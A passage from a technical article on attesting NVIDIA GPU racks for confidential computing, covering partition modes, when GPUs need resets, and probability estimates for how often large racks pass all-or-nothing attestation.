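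NVIDIA gives operators a similar choice about reduced layouts in systems that join two chassis. NVIDIA's *Manage Partitions* describes two modes for when links between the chassis fail and there are no spares. One disconnects some GPUs so that the rest keep their full bandwidth, and the other keeps every GPU at a lower bandwidth. An attestation policy could express the same preference, but these modes respond to broken links, not to attestation results.

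### When does a GPU need a reset?

Excluding a tray and later bringing it back means moving GPUs between partitions. The January 2026 notes introduce two modes for this:

| Mode | What happens when a GPU moves |
|---|---|
| Multi-tenancy (the default) | The GPU needs a reset before it can work in the new partition |
| Trusted | The GPU can start work without a reset or a service restart |

NVIDIA doesn't explain the reasons in the notes, but the mode names suggest them. In Multi-tenancy mode, a GPU might go from one customer to another, and a reset helps clear what the previous customer left behind. Trusted mode makes sense when one organisation controls all the partitions, such as a lab that rents the whole rack and moves GPUs between its own projects.

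In an example from NVIDIA, an administrator splits a rack into two partitions of 36 GPUs. The four GPUs in the first compute tray still show partition numbers that match neither new partition. The correct number appears only after a reset or a reboot of the tray. NVIDIA warns that changing partitions disrupts running jobs and advises scheduling a maintenance window.

In confidential mode, the reset also ends the GPU's session with the driver, so that is a good time to attest the GPU again. Trusted mode doesn't force this break in the session, so a customer whose operator uses it should attest every GPU that joins the partition, even one that recently passed attestation in another partition.

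The operator chooses the mode through the Fabric Manager setting `MNNVL_NVLINK_PARTITION_MODE`, and a change takes effect when NMX-C restarts. NVIDIA's list of measurements for GB200 switch trays doesn't include this setting, so the customer probably has to trust the operator to report the mode correctly.

### The chance that every device passes

Large units fail all-or-nothing attestation more often than small ones. If each device passes independently with probability *p*, a unit of *n* devices passes with probability *pⁿ*.

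A Hopper baseboard has 12 devices to attest. A rack with 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and 18 switch chips has 126. (The previous section also counted 126 reports for a GB200 rack, but only by coincidence, since that count included several reports for each switch tray and none for the CPUs.) The values of *p* below are assumptions, because there seem to be no public figures for how often these devices fail attestation.

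| Chance that one device passes | All 12 pass | All 126 pass |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.6% | 28.2% |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 88.2% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 98.7% |

If each device passes attestation 99.9% of the time, about one baseboard in 84 fails, compared with about one rack in eight. For the rack to pass as often as the baseboard, each device in the rack would have to fail about a tenth as often.

Under the same assumptions, we can estimate how much it helps to accept reduced layouts. A compute tray has six of these devices and a switch tray has two, and a single failure excludes the tray.

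| Policy, with *p* at 99.9% | Chance that the rack is usable |
|---|---|
| Every device must pass | 88.2% |
| One switch tray may be out | 89.7% |
| One compute tray may be out | 97.7% |
| One of each may be out | 99.5% |

Tolerating a missing switch tray barely changes the result, because only 18 of the 126 devices are switch chips. Most of the gain comes from tolerating a missing compute tray. That makes the unanswered question about NVLink keys more important, because the customer needs to know that the excluded GPUs can't get a key.

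The assumption that devices fail independently is weak, though, because devices in a rack often run the same firmware and driver and rely on the same verifier. If the operator installs a bad firmware update on every GPU, all 72 can fail together. A missing manifest, a revoked certificate or an outage at the verification service can have the same effect.

According to an NVIDIA advisory, repaired Hopper GPUs could fail attestation on drivers older than r550.127.05, although nobody had tampered with them. The repair permanently turns off faulty memory channels so that the GPU can keep working. This changes the GPU's measurements, and the older drivers didn't recognise the change as legitimate. An operator with several repaired GPUs on an old driver could see them all fail for this reason. The remedy is a newer driver, so replacing the GPUs would waste money.

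Shared causes of failure can make the simple formula wrong in either direction. Suppose the only possible failure is an event that hits all 126 devices at once, with a probability of 0.1%. Each device still passes 99.9% of the time, but so does the rack, so the formula's 88.2% is far too low. If instead the devices fail independently, as before, and a bad update adds a 1% chance of a rack-wide failure, the chance that everything passes falls to 87.3%. Accepting reduced layouts raises it only to 98.5%, because a spare tray doesn't help when every tray has the same fault.

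To guard against shared causes, an operator can update one compute tray at a time, attesting each and continuing only if it passes. The rack will contain two firmware versions during the update, so the customer's policy has to accept both until the last tray passes. The customer should then remove the old version from the policy, particularly if the update fixed a security flaw.
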